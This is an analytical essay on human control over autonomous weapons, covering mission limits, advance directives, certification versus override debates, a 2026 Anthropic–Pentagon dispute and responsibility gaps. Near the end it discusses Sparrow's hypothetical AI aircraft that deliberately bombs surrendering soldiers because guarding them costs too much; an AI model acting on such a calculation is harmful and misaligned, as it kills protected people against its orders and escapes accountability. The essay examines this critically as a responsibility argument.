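The same munition could still attack a civilian. Engineers can prove that software has no memory errors because they can define exactly which bytes a program may touch. They have no such definition of a civilian in terms of pixels, so they cannot prove that the software will recognise one. Whether a person is a lawful target may also depend on something no camera recorded, such as whether they have surrendered. Image-recognition software could be free of memory errors and still label every tractor a tank. Engineers might also prove that small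 changes to a picture never alter its label, but the label could still be wrong.

Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that clients still need experts, but recognising a civilian is a clear example of this difficulty.

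Engineers could prove more about the parts of a weapon that follow exact rules. For the radar-hunting munition, they might prove that the software always disarms the warhead after receiving an order to stop, or that it never starts an attack when its recorded position is outside the assigned area. The first proof would make an operator's override more dependable, though it could not ensure that the order gets through the jamming. The protection offered by the second would depend on the recorded position being right. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite navigation signals, the munition could attack a village ten kilometres outside its area while still following the proven rule.

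## Limits on target, area and time set before launch

Before each mission, a commander decides what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Engineers may be able to prove that a munition never starts an attack outside its assigned area, but the commander still has to choose that area. These limits differ from design because the commander sets them for a single mission, perhaps knowing that refugees will cross a valley at noon, and from override because the commander sets them before launch.

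### Limits on past weapons

In several American weapons, tight limits on target, area or time can make up for looser limits on the others. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, describes CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy introduced in 1979. It sat on the deep ocean floor, listened for enemy submarines and released a torpedo when it heard one. Nobody supervised it after activation. Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. With such tight limits on target and area, leaving the mine active for a long time added little danger.

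The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s had a harder task because its target moved. If the missile did not find the ship where the crew expected, it searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. The radius of that area grows in proportion to flight time, so doubling the flight time quadruples the area. A commander who sets a smaller search area risks a miss.

LOCAAS, a small munition for hunting mobile missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it. They worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially over larger areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

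The United States did field the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small warheads called skeets over a group of vehicles. Each skeet picks its own armoured vehicle within seconds, in an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. CNAS uses the skeets to argue against requiring an override on every weapon, since an army would need 40 operators to watch 40 skeets for a few seconds. The argument is good for weapons with limits this tight, but it does not extend to LOCAAS, which had a search area some 2,300 times larger.

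The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for weapons to complete engagements within a "timeframe and geographic area" that match what commanders and operators intend. Scharre notes that the 2012 version mentioned only time. The draft text that states are discussing in Geneva also includes such limits.

### Three ways to reduce uncertainty

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, provides the most detailed framework for such limits. It sorts ways to reduce or compensate for the user's uncertainty about a strike into three groups.

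Limits on the weapon restrict the type of target, the area and duration of the search, and the size and number of the warheads. They also include fail-safes, such as self-destruction if the weapon leaves the search area. Commanders can also put mapped schools and hospitals on a no-strike list. These limits work best against things that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, because a house or a bus can become, or stop being, a military target during the search.

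Limits on the environment keep conditions close to what the commander assumed. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn civilian ships and aircraft away by radio. Armies have put fences and warning signs around minefields. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures failed to protect civilians, and many states banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty.

Human-machine interaction, the last group, lets people deal with whatever uncertainty remains. It includes training, supervision and the ability to intervene. It can take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing rule that the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke worked out:

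**people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer**

If each warhead counts as a payload, five munitions need 11 people. The earlier timing example needed three operators, but it counted only the time to review each attack. Murphy and Burke also want people watching the surroundings and the machines.

Boulanin and colleagues sometimes say that every foreseeable mission will need measures from all three groups, but elsewhere they accept that a weapon aimed only at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances. The second position seems more plausible, given mines like CAPTOR. Boulanin and colleagues are stricter about weapons that target people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment and no limit set beforehand can allow for that.

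How much the commander has to judge in advance also depends on when an attack legally begins. Some lawyers say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers everything in the area that fits its target profile, much as a mine endangers people before anyone steps on it. On their view, a six-hour search over a whole district is a single attack. This fits the ICRC's position that the commander must judge the whole attack before launch, which implies that the limits are too wide if the commander can't do so.

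### The same munition on two missions

A commander could send a munition with both a radio receiver and a camera after either radars or vehicles. Its first mission might be to hunt warship radars for ten minutes within 2 kilometres of a point in the open sea, and its second to hunt military vehicles near a town for six hours.

At sea, the commander can work out how much water has to be empty of civilian ships at the start:

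**clear radius = search radius + fastest civilian speed × time since the last look**

A ship doing 25 knots covers 7.7 kilometres in ten minutes. If the staff have just confirmed that no civilian ship is within 9.7 kilometres of the point, no civilian ship moving at that speed can enter the search area before the munition stops. The table shows what happens if the commander allows more time.

| Time since the last look | Clear radius | Area the staff must check |
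|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 9.7 km | 300 km² |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | 2,000 km² |
| 1 hour | 48 km | 7,300 km² |
| 6 hours | 280 km | 246,000 km² |

The last area is about the size of the United Kingdom. The time also has to be counted from when the staff last looked, which may be well before launch. If their information is 20 minutes old at launch and the munition takes ten minutes to arrive, a ten-minute search needs a clear radius of 33 kilometres.

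During a six-hour search near the town, a car driving at 60 kilometres an hour could arrive from 360 kilometres away. No staff can clear an area that large, so the commander has to assume that civilian traffic will pass through. If 200 civilian vehicles an hour do so and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a target, the munition has about a 70 percent chance of making at least one such mistake over the six hours, unless it finds a real target first. Over 30 minutes, the chance is about 10 percent.

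| | Ten minutes, radars at sea | Six hours, vehicles near a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target's status | A warship could surrender, but probably won't in that time | A truck may stop carrying troops, or start carrying the wounded |
| Civilians nearby | Hardly any can arrive | Traffic changes all day, and people may flee the town |
| Friendly forces | The navy knows its ships' courses | Troops may advance into the area |
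| The wider war | A sudden ceasefire is unlikely | A ceasefire may begin |
| Work left for design | Ignore the radar of any boat the staff missed, and stop on time | Tell military from civilian vehicles for hours, in changing light and traffic |
| Work left for override | Very little | Everything the camera cannot show, for the whole six hours |

On the first mission, the limits remove most of the danger. The main remaining risk is that the staff were wrong about what is in the area, for example because they overlooked a fishing boat, and the target profile gives some protection against that. On the second mission, the limits exclude very little, so the mission depends on the operator staying alert for six hours and the link withstanding jamming for that whole time.

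A commander who wants to search near the town all day could instead order 24 searches of 15 minutes and have the area checked again before each one. This is slower, and each search needs either a working link or a new launch, but somebody renews the decision each time using current information. The commander could also wait to use the munition until a surveillance drone has spotted a column of tanks.

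If it works, a limit on the number of attacks also caps the number of wrong attacks, even when the weapon's software is terrible and nobody can contact it. A drone that carries eight missiles but is allowed to fire only two can make at most two wrong attacks on that mission, though each missile can still kill many people. A single-use munition has this limit built in, but the limit gives little protection when an army launches 200 of them.

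### Recording instructions in advance

Commanders could also write down what the weapon should do if circumstances change. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls such a document an "advance control directive". The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would refuse, in case they become unable to decide for themselves.

Devitt's directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, the legal obligations, who is responsible for which functions, and what data the weapon must keep for later review. It should also cover inaction, since the commander might have to decide, for instance, whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

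The commander would prepare the directive in a simulator, with lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience. The simulator would slow down a missile or cyber attack so they could think through each decision, and speed up the tedious weeks of an undersea patrol. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the weapon thoroughly. More senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points and would take ultimate responsibility for its use.

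This could improve on a list of limits because the instructions can be conditional. In the two missions above, the commander might set the munition to carry on if it loses its link at sea, where little can change in ten minutes, but to return at once if it loses the link near the town. Without such an instruction, engineers would have to choose a single response for all missions.

Devitt admits there is a lot of evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Battles are at least as hard to foresee. Devitt gives the example of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led British forces to disaster. The soldiers there could still depart from their plan, but an autonomous weapon cannot reconsider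 its directive.

Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. This makes directives most convincing for narrow jobs, such as a torpedo sent to disable one ship. Near the town, a directive would either be enormous or leave out most of what could happen. Devitt also expects armies to build a library of directives so that later ones take less work. That is probably necessary, but tired staff could then easily copy the last mission's directive and change the date.

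### How limits fail

**The area changes.** The calculation at sea covers only things that move at a known speed and that the staff could see, so it leaves out a submarine that surfaces or survivors in the water after another strike. An enemy can also respond to the limits. If a radar crew knows that the munition searches for ten minutes, it can switch off its radar for longer than that. If a commander puts schools on a no-strike list, the enemy may park its next radar beside a school.

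Some limits are much easier for a weapon to follow than others. A time limit needs only a clock, and running out of fuel ends the search even if the clock fails. An area limit depends on accurate position data, which an enemy can falsify. A target limit depends on reliable recognition, and an instruction to break off if civilians appear depends on the weapon detecting them.

Telling the weapon to stop when it is unsure does not solve this, because it can be confident and wrong. Devitt describes a ground robot that is 95 percent confident it sees an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the picture fits the software's model, and the truck may be a cardboard cut-out built to fool the sensor. In fog, the software might mistake every vehicle for a truck. Commanders should therefore rely most on the limits that need the least perception, which in practice means keeping searches short.

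**Commanders widen the limits.** Tight limits make weapons fail to find targets, so a commander who is short of munitions and losing aircraft to an enemy radar has a strong reason to allow a longer search. At sea, extending the search from ten minutes to 30 makes the area that the staff must check nearly seven times larger, and they may not have the aircraft to check it.

American leaders turned down LOCAAS because its limits were too loose, but they were not under pressure to win an immediate battle. Armies seldom publish the limits they set in war, so outsiders can't tell how often commanders stretch them. Engineers could build in a maximum search time that crews can't override, and an army could require a senior officer to approve any search longer than usual. Both measures make the weapon less flexible, and an army under enough pressure can rewrite the software or the rule.

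### Intervention as risk management

If limits can fail, commanders need a way to decide how much power to intervene they should keep. The legal scholar McFarland treats this as a problem of risk management in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*. McFarland points out that the laws of war do not require any specific type or amount of human intervention, only enough for people to carry out their legal duties. To do that, they need enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon as circumstances change.

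How much ability to intervene is enough varies, and armed forces already accept almost none with some missiles and mines. An autonomous weapon may reduce the need for intervention, or the possibility of it, without making an unlawful result more likely. McFarland therefore sees the responsible person's job as watching for developments that raise the risk of a violation to an unacceptable level, and responding to them.

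Few such developments are possible during the ten-minute mission at sea, so the commander could probably accept a munition with no link. For the six-hour mission near a town, where many are likely, the commander needs either a person who can see them and act or a shorter mission. Limits and overrides can partly replace each other because both reduce the same risk.

The risks McFarland lists as specific to autonomous weapons include unexpected behavior in complex software and "runaway failure", in which a weapon keeps malfunctioning and no person can intervene. Limits on time and on the number of attacks help most with runaway failure, because they end it even if nobody has noticed the fault.

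McFarland's summary gives no threshold for unacceptable risk, and commanders under pressure will tend to choose a generous one. His example of mines also partly weakens his argument. Armies tolerated unattended mines for a long time, but many states later gave up anti-personnel mines after deciding that they had harmed too many civilians. Boulanin and colleagues would add that a low risk is not enough by itself, because the law also requires people to make judgements about the particular attack. A commander who sends a munition out for ten minutes over water the staff have just checked can make those judgements before launch, but one who relies on a low average error rate over six hours has not made them for any of the vehicles that will drive past.

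## Whether reliable design can replace the power to intervene

If a weapon makes fewer mistakes than the people it would replace, an army may see little reason to pay for an operator who can stop it. Mary Cummings, the robotics professor and former Navy pilot who wrote the Technology and Society article on lethal autonomous weapons, argues that states should require proof of good performance instead. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that people must take an active part in every attack. Both believe that people decide badly when they have only seconds, and Sharkey cites one of Cummings's experiments as evidence.

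### The argument for certification

Cummings considers "meaningful human control" too vague to be a useful standard. It could mean launching a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or watching it until impact with the power to abort. She proposes "meaningful human certification" in its place. Her argument has four steps:

1. People make the most important choice before launch, when they decide what to attack and under what conditions.
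2. Operators who have to decide under pressure often get it wrong.
3. Testers can certify that a weapon does better than people would in the same conditions.
4. States should therefore require certification, not an operator who can step in.

Cummings uses the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three journalists and injured more than 20 people, to show how much depends on the choice before launch. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. The bomb hit the location people had selected, so a stop button would have helped only if someone had noticed in time that the building was an embassy. But the case also shows that people can choose the wrong target before launch, and a more accurate weapon does not correct that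 mistake.

That choice also determines less when the target moves or has yet to appear. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher Tamburrini make this objection to a Dutch government position that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They accept that this can work for targets that planners have already found and mapped, but consider it largely unhelpful when forces attack targets as they turn up. Cummings agrees that such attacks are much harder, which is why she also requires proof that the weapon can recognise its target.

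As further evidence of operators' mistakes, Cummings cites a government investigation that counted 130 human errors behind the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown. Some weapons send back pictures until impact, which gives a pilot a chance to steer them away, but she thinks stress and lack of time make this a poor safeguard. In her 2006 experiment, people supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight with a computer that recommended what to do. When they only had to approve its recommendations, they were significantly less accurate if the computer was wrong.

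Cummings concludes from such evidence that people should have less to do during an attack, while Sharkey concludes that they need more time and a larger part in the decision. Either could be right, depending on whether the fighting allows more time.

Cummings's certification has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and sets the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, the manufacturer and the armed service prove that the weapon identifies the target and responds to unexpected events better than people would, and that it respects the rules of engagement. Both would have to meet international standards, which do not exist yet, and show that the weapon is well protected against hacking.

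Her example of a weapon that passes is the Tomahawk in its land-attack role. It can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of about a metre, using stored images of the scene and no machine learning. However, a person has already picked the building, so the missile's success is weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

Cummings conceded in 2019 that the technology did not meet her standard for moving or newly discovered targets and would not in the near future. Image-recognition software misidentified ordinary vehicles, such as a school bus, when they lay at odd angles, and engineers could not predict when this would happen. She therefore wanted people to keep identifying such targets for the time being, but thought armies would be obliged to use a weapon if it ever proved better at the task. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so her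 concession no longer establishes that a weapon could not meet her standard.

Whether a weapon is "better than people" also depends on which people it is compared with. A fighter pilot flying past a helicopter is easier to beat than an operator with a live picture and two minutes to look at it. A fair test compares the weapon with the best arrangement the army could actually use. If people do the job well, testers need more trials to prove that the weapon does it better. By the rule of three, they need about 150 trials without an error to show that a weapon errs less often than people who make one wrong attack in 50, but 3,000 if people make only one in 1,000.

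Even a weapon that passes this test might do better with a person watching it. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have made image-recognition software mistake turtles for rifles, an error a person would have noticed at once. A certificate that compares the weapon with a person does not show that the weapon works better alone than with a person supervising it. This is the main gap in Cummings's argument. She could reply that a hurried operator will also stop attacks that should go ahead, so the benefit of adding a person has to be demonstrated too.

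### The American claim about automation

In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also defends a large role for design. It distinguishes judgement over the use of force from control over the weapon, and says that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation".

They give two different reasons. One is that automating basic tasks gives an operator more time to understand the wider situation, which supports helping operators rather than removing them. The other is that automatic functions can sometimes carry out people's intentions better by taking control away from them. Their example is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to fly into the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

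The Air Force system's designers knew the right answer in advance because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, but nobody knows in advance whether a particular truck will be a lawful target. A false alarm in the Air Force system usually causes an unnecessary climb, whereas a false alarm in a weapon can kill someone. The example therefore supports automatic ways of stopping an attack better than automatic ways of starting one. Cummings imagines a weapon that, in its last few seconds of flight, detects a child and steers somewhere less harmful faster than any operator could. This would replace an override, but only in situations the weapon's designers had foreseen.

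American officials don't claim that reliable design is always enough. They count an attack on an authorised target as "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for example because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire. Their policy therefore keeps the operator's input as a fallback.

### The argument for keeping the power to stop an attack

The opposing argument, which Sharkey and Amoroso and Tamburrini share in outline, also has four steps:

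1. The law requires people to judge circumstances that can change during an attack.
2. No set of tests covers every circumstance.
3. A person who can stop the attack can catch what the designers missed.
4. Armies must therefore keep a person who can do so.

American officials accept that people have legal duties but deny that a machine must make legal assessments for them. A commander could confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex that is a military objective as a whole, much as artillery can lawfully shell such an area. Or engineers could make the weapon respond only to signals that civilian equipment does not emit. These measures identify the target but not what is next to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that an enemy can quickly move a radar near a school or hospital.

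In an article for ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, Sharkey writes that nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will comply with international law. Nobody can guarantee this of soldiers either, so a demand for guarantees would rule out nearly all fighting. The argument needs only the weaker claim that testers will miss some situations, which the limits of testing support well.

The weakest step is the claim that a person will catch errors that designers missed, and Sharkey explains why. People under pressure rely on fast, automatic thinking, so they suppress doubt and invent stories to fit a few facts. An operator may decide that men loading rakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or that a man shooting at a wolf to protect his goats is a fighter. The operator could correct the second mistake by looking around, but only with enough time and a camera that can turn. Sharkey therefore wants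 operators to have much more than the ability to stop an attack.

### Varying the requirement by weapon and setting

Sharkey sorts control over weapons into five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt his levels with small changes but draw different conclusions from them.

| Level | What happens | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal, with full awareness of the target area, time to think and a way to abort | Required by default |
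| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person properly considers each one | Required by default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Possible for planned attacks on known targets, or in places with no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks unless a person vetoes it | Unacceptable | Possible for defence against objects such as missiles |
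| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Ruled out, unless the limits on area and time are extremely tight |

An ordinary on-the-loop override is level 4 on Sharkey's scale, so his argument does not support the claim that a stop button is enough to put an autonomous weapon under human control. His argument would also prohibit the automatic mode of missile defences such as Phalanx, even though crews depend on it and it rarely endangers civilians. For this reason, Amoroso and Tamburrini think that applying equally strict rules to every weapon goes too far.

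They would have states agree on "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule describes the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities, and the "then" part gives the level of human control required. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and works in a sufficiently orderly setting, an operator must supervise it and be able to veto its choices. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm makes a weapon harder to predict, which is a reason to require level 1 or 2. Any weapon not covered by an agreed rule must also meet one of those levels.

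In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, an earlier version of their proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted a human veto as sufficient control for any weapon defending an occupied site or vehicle. They later restricted this to weapons that attack only objects, so a human would have to approve each attack by a sentry gun that guards a base against soldiers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's hardest case is the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a "kill box" chosen by its user. The missile cannot loiter, so users have to believe that there are targets in the box before they fire. Amoroso and Tamburrini still make no exception for it, because the missile selects which object to hit. They note that an early version could work only this way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a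 person pick the target with a laser. This shows that the missile's users had doubts about it in Afghanistan, where civilians were often nearby, but not that they would have had the same doubts in a tank battle in an empty desert.

The ten-minute search for warships in recently checked water might qualify for the narrow exception at level 5. CAPTOR, the American seabed mine, probably would not because it stayed active for so long, even though it posed very little danger to civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini evidently care about whether people can be said to have chosen the target, as well as the risk of a mistake.

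Under the default rule, any state can also block an exception for a perfectly safe weapon by withholding its agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this drawback for the sake of caution. They prefer it to rules that permit whatever they do not cover, since armies could use those gaps to field weapons that nobody had agreed to.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Some objections to relying on design would disappear if weapons became reliable enough. The AI company Anthropic raised several of these objections in early 2026, when it refused to let the American military use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The military was already using Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

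Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most capable AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they needed did not exist. But he also thought that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

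Like Cummings in 2019, Amodei was saying "not yet". He was judging the models of February 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since then, so finding out whether his judgement still holds would require testing newer systems. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) connects the company's position to the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Better target recognition would help most with distinction and less with proportionality, which also depends on the military advantage the commander expects from an attack.

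The Pentagon's reply came mainly from Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael argued that the right amount of autonomy depends on the risk. He said that if the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, a person might be unable to identify the target by eye, while an automatic response in space would endanger few people. He also asked who could object to a laser that automatically shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers.

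Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions for such cases, but that he could not foresee every use over the next 20 years. The Pentagon therefore insisted on "all lawful use". Anthropic disputed parts of his account. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same disagreement over the terms in emails between Michael and Amodei that a court later released.

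Michael also objected to a company setting the limits at all. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he argued that Congress, the president and government agencies should make these rules, and that the department already had many regulations on autonomy. He wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications". According to Defense Daily, he said the Pentagon did not intend to use AI to employ weapons without human involvement.

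None of this answers Amodei's claim about reliability. Michael's examples are defences against missiles and drones, for which Amoroso and Tamburrini would also accept a veto, and Phalanx has done similar work for decades without a large AI model. Amodei's claim also has little bearing on a munition that recognises radars using simple rules. If Anthropic did offer those exceptions, the two sides were closer on which weapons are acceptable than the quarrel suggests. A better model would not settle their remaining disagreement about who should decide when a system is reliable enough.

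In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in September. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. This is a fair point about design in general, since a built-in safeguard that stops a weapon at the wrong moment can also get people killed.

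In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

### The argument from dignity

A weapon that never misidentified anyone would still face the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that decisions affecting lives in war belong to people, who can understand what it means to take a life. They quote the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that soldiers must acknowledge the personhood of their enemies even while fighting them. When an autonomous weapon attacks someone, nobody has decided whether that particular person should live or die, and Sparrow finds this "profoundly disrespectful".

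The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a lion does not disrespect the prey it hunts, and that a robot following its program does not disrespect a soldier either. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces a moral decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. Her comparison also leaves out the people who launched the robot. If a zookeeper let a lion loose on someone, the moral question would be about the zookeeper's conduct.

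But if the people who launch the weapon are responsible for the decision, perhaps a person did make it. Soldiers who shell a wood full of enemy troops do not consider each person in it, and few people think this alone makes artillery an affront to dignity. Defenders of the argument can reply that the gunners at least chose to attack those troops at that moment, whereas a commander who starts a six-hour search may have no particular people in mind. This is a difference of degree, and Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some limited autonomous targeting is compatible with dignity.

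If the argument from dignity is sound, an override is not enough. When an operator has a veto and does nothing, a person may die without anyone having thought about them. Dignity would seem to require someone to consider each human target and approve the attack. This is impossible in a fast battle, and even when there is time, the operator can easily do it carelessly. The argument also has little force against a weapon that shoots down missiles, since they carry no people.

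Putting dignity first can also lead to more deaths. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks, an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill one civilian and careful soldiers would wrongly kill three. Someone who puts dignity first must either accept the two extra deaths or say how many extra deaths would justify using the weapon. Cummings would use it, so the two could disagree about the weapon even if they agreed on every test result.

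### A perfect weapon without an override, and a poor one with it

Even if a munition always attacked exactly what its designers and commander specified, most of the case for an override would remain, because mistakes could still come from the instructions or from events after launch. If nobody could recall the munition and it was given the coordinates of the Chinese embassy by mistake, it would destroy the embassy. It would also continue its attack after a ceasefire, unless someone had given it a way to receive notice of one.

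A more capable munition might detect every change that made an attack unlawful, including a surrender, and stop by itself. An override would then not be needed to prevent unlawful attacks. A commander might still want one to call off a lawful attack, perhaps because peace talks had started, and the argument from dignity would still apply if the targets were people. Testers would also struggle to certify the munition's legal judgements.

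Suppose that a munition errs in 20 percent of attacks, but an attentive supervisor with a clear view and enough time catches 80 percent of its errors. In 1,000 attacks it makes 200 errors, of which 40 get past the supervisor. An unsupervised munition that errs in 1 percent of attacks makes only 10. To match that, the supervisor would have to catch 95 percent of the first munition's errors. Sharkey could reply that a person should choose the targets, so that the munition's poor recognition matters less. That would work, but the munition would no longer be autonomous. If a weapon chooses its own targets, a good supervisor cannot make up for very poor design.

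### How much a second check adds

Using both forms of control can work better than using either alone:

**share of attacks that still go wrong = share that design gets wrong × share of those errors the operator misses**

If a weapon's design leads to errors in 1 percent of attacks and the operator catches 80 percent of them, 0.2 percent of attacks still go wrong. But if the operator sees only the weapon's own sensor picture and catches, say, 20 percent of the errors, 0.8 percent of attacks go wrong and the second check adds very little. A cardboard truck that fools the weapon's camera will often fool a person looking through the same camera. A view from another drone, or a report from troops nearby, would probably help more than a second operator at the same screen.

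Jamming further weakens the operator's veto. If an operator catches 80 percent of errors when the link works, but the link works in only 70 percent of attacks, the operator catches 56 percent of errors overall. If the weapon would otherwise err in 1 percent of attacks, 0.44 percent still go wrong.

The two forms of control also affect each other, because operators pay less attention to a weapon that hardly ever fails. Suppose that cutting the weapon's error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent causes the operator's catch rate to fall from 80 percent to 20 percent. The share of attacks that go wrong then drops from 0.2 percent to 0.08 percent, so a tenfold reduction in the weapon's errors reduces the errors that get past the operator by a factor of only two and a half.

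Operators also stop attacks they should have allowed. The table covers a hypothetical case of 10,000 attacks in which the operator wrongly stops 2 percent of the correct ones.

| Design errors | Operator catches | Wrong attacks prevented | Wrong attacks left | Correct attacks stopped | Correct attacks stopped for each wrong one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 198 | 2.5 |
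| 1% | 20% | 20 | 80 | 198 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8 | 2 | 200 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 2 | 8 | 200 | 100 |

Losing ten good attacks to prevent one wrongful strike may be acceptable when a munition targets radars, but not when a ship is under missile attack. This difference supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea of varying the requirement. The last row supports Cummings, because an inattentive operator who checks every attack by a very reliable weapon mostly prevents good attacks.

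However, an operator can be useful without second-guessing every attack. Most wrongly stopped attacks would probably result from operators doubting the weapon's identification of the target. An operator could instead intervene only on information that the weapon cannot sense, such as a ceasefire, an advance by friendly troops or a line of refugees spotted by another drone. That operator would stop few correct attacks and catch errors that better recognition cannot prevent. This arrangement makes sense only once the weapon recognises its targets well. Until then, someone still has to check each target before the weapon attacks it.

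## Who is responsible under each form of control

Even a very accurate weapon can make mistakes for which nobody can fairly be blamed. When an artillery crew shells the wrong village, an inquiry can often find the person who entered the wrong coordinates. A munition that chooses its own targets might err far less often and so cause fewer deaths, but an inquiry into one of its errors may find that everyone involved did their job properly.

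In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires at least that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill them. He thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person was and what their reasons were. Courts also cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can say who committed them.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its orders were clear and its sensors worked, but it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face one here, and argues as follows:

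1. Armies should not use a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns can make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders influence the machine's choices without determining them.
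4. The machine is not responsible, because people can only hold something responsible if they could punish it, and a machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

He compares these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be blamed.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He concedes that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss. The same comparison still fits a munition that matches radar signals against a fixed profile. His argument concerns machines that act on something like their own reasons, and he admits that the boundary is fuzzy.

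Critics usually dispute the third step. A commander can be answerable for a weapon's choices without determining each one. According to Devitt, people are to blame for a decision if they had the knowledge and ability to make it, could reasonably foresee its consequences and were not coerced. A commander who knows that the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target cannot predict which one it will attack, but can foresee that on a busy road it will eventually attack one. Similarly, someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is answerable if it bites a child, even though the dog chose which child to bite. Designers are also answerable for failures they should have expected, such as poor recognition at night in a weapon that armies will obviously use at night.

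This reply doesn't cover every case. If the risk was small, well understood and worth taking, the commander decided reasonably, and it would be unfair to punish them for the result. Devitt gives the example of an expert archer who waits for a lull in the wind before shooting. If the shot still misses, the cause is bad luck, not incompetence. Sparrow accepts that accidents like this happen in any war. He objects to weapons for which "nobody is to blame" would be the normal finding, and an army can largely avoid that outcome by not launching weapons whose failures it does not understand.

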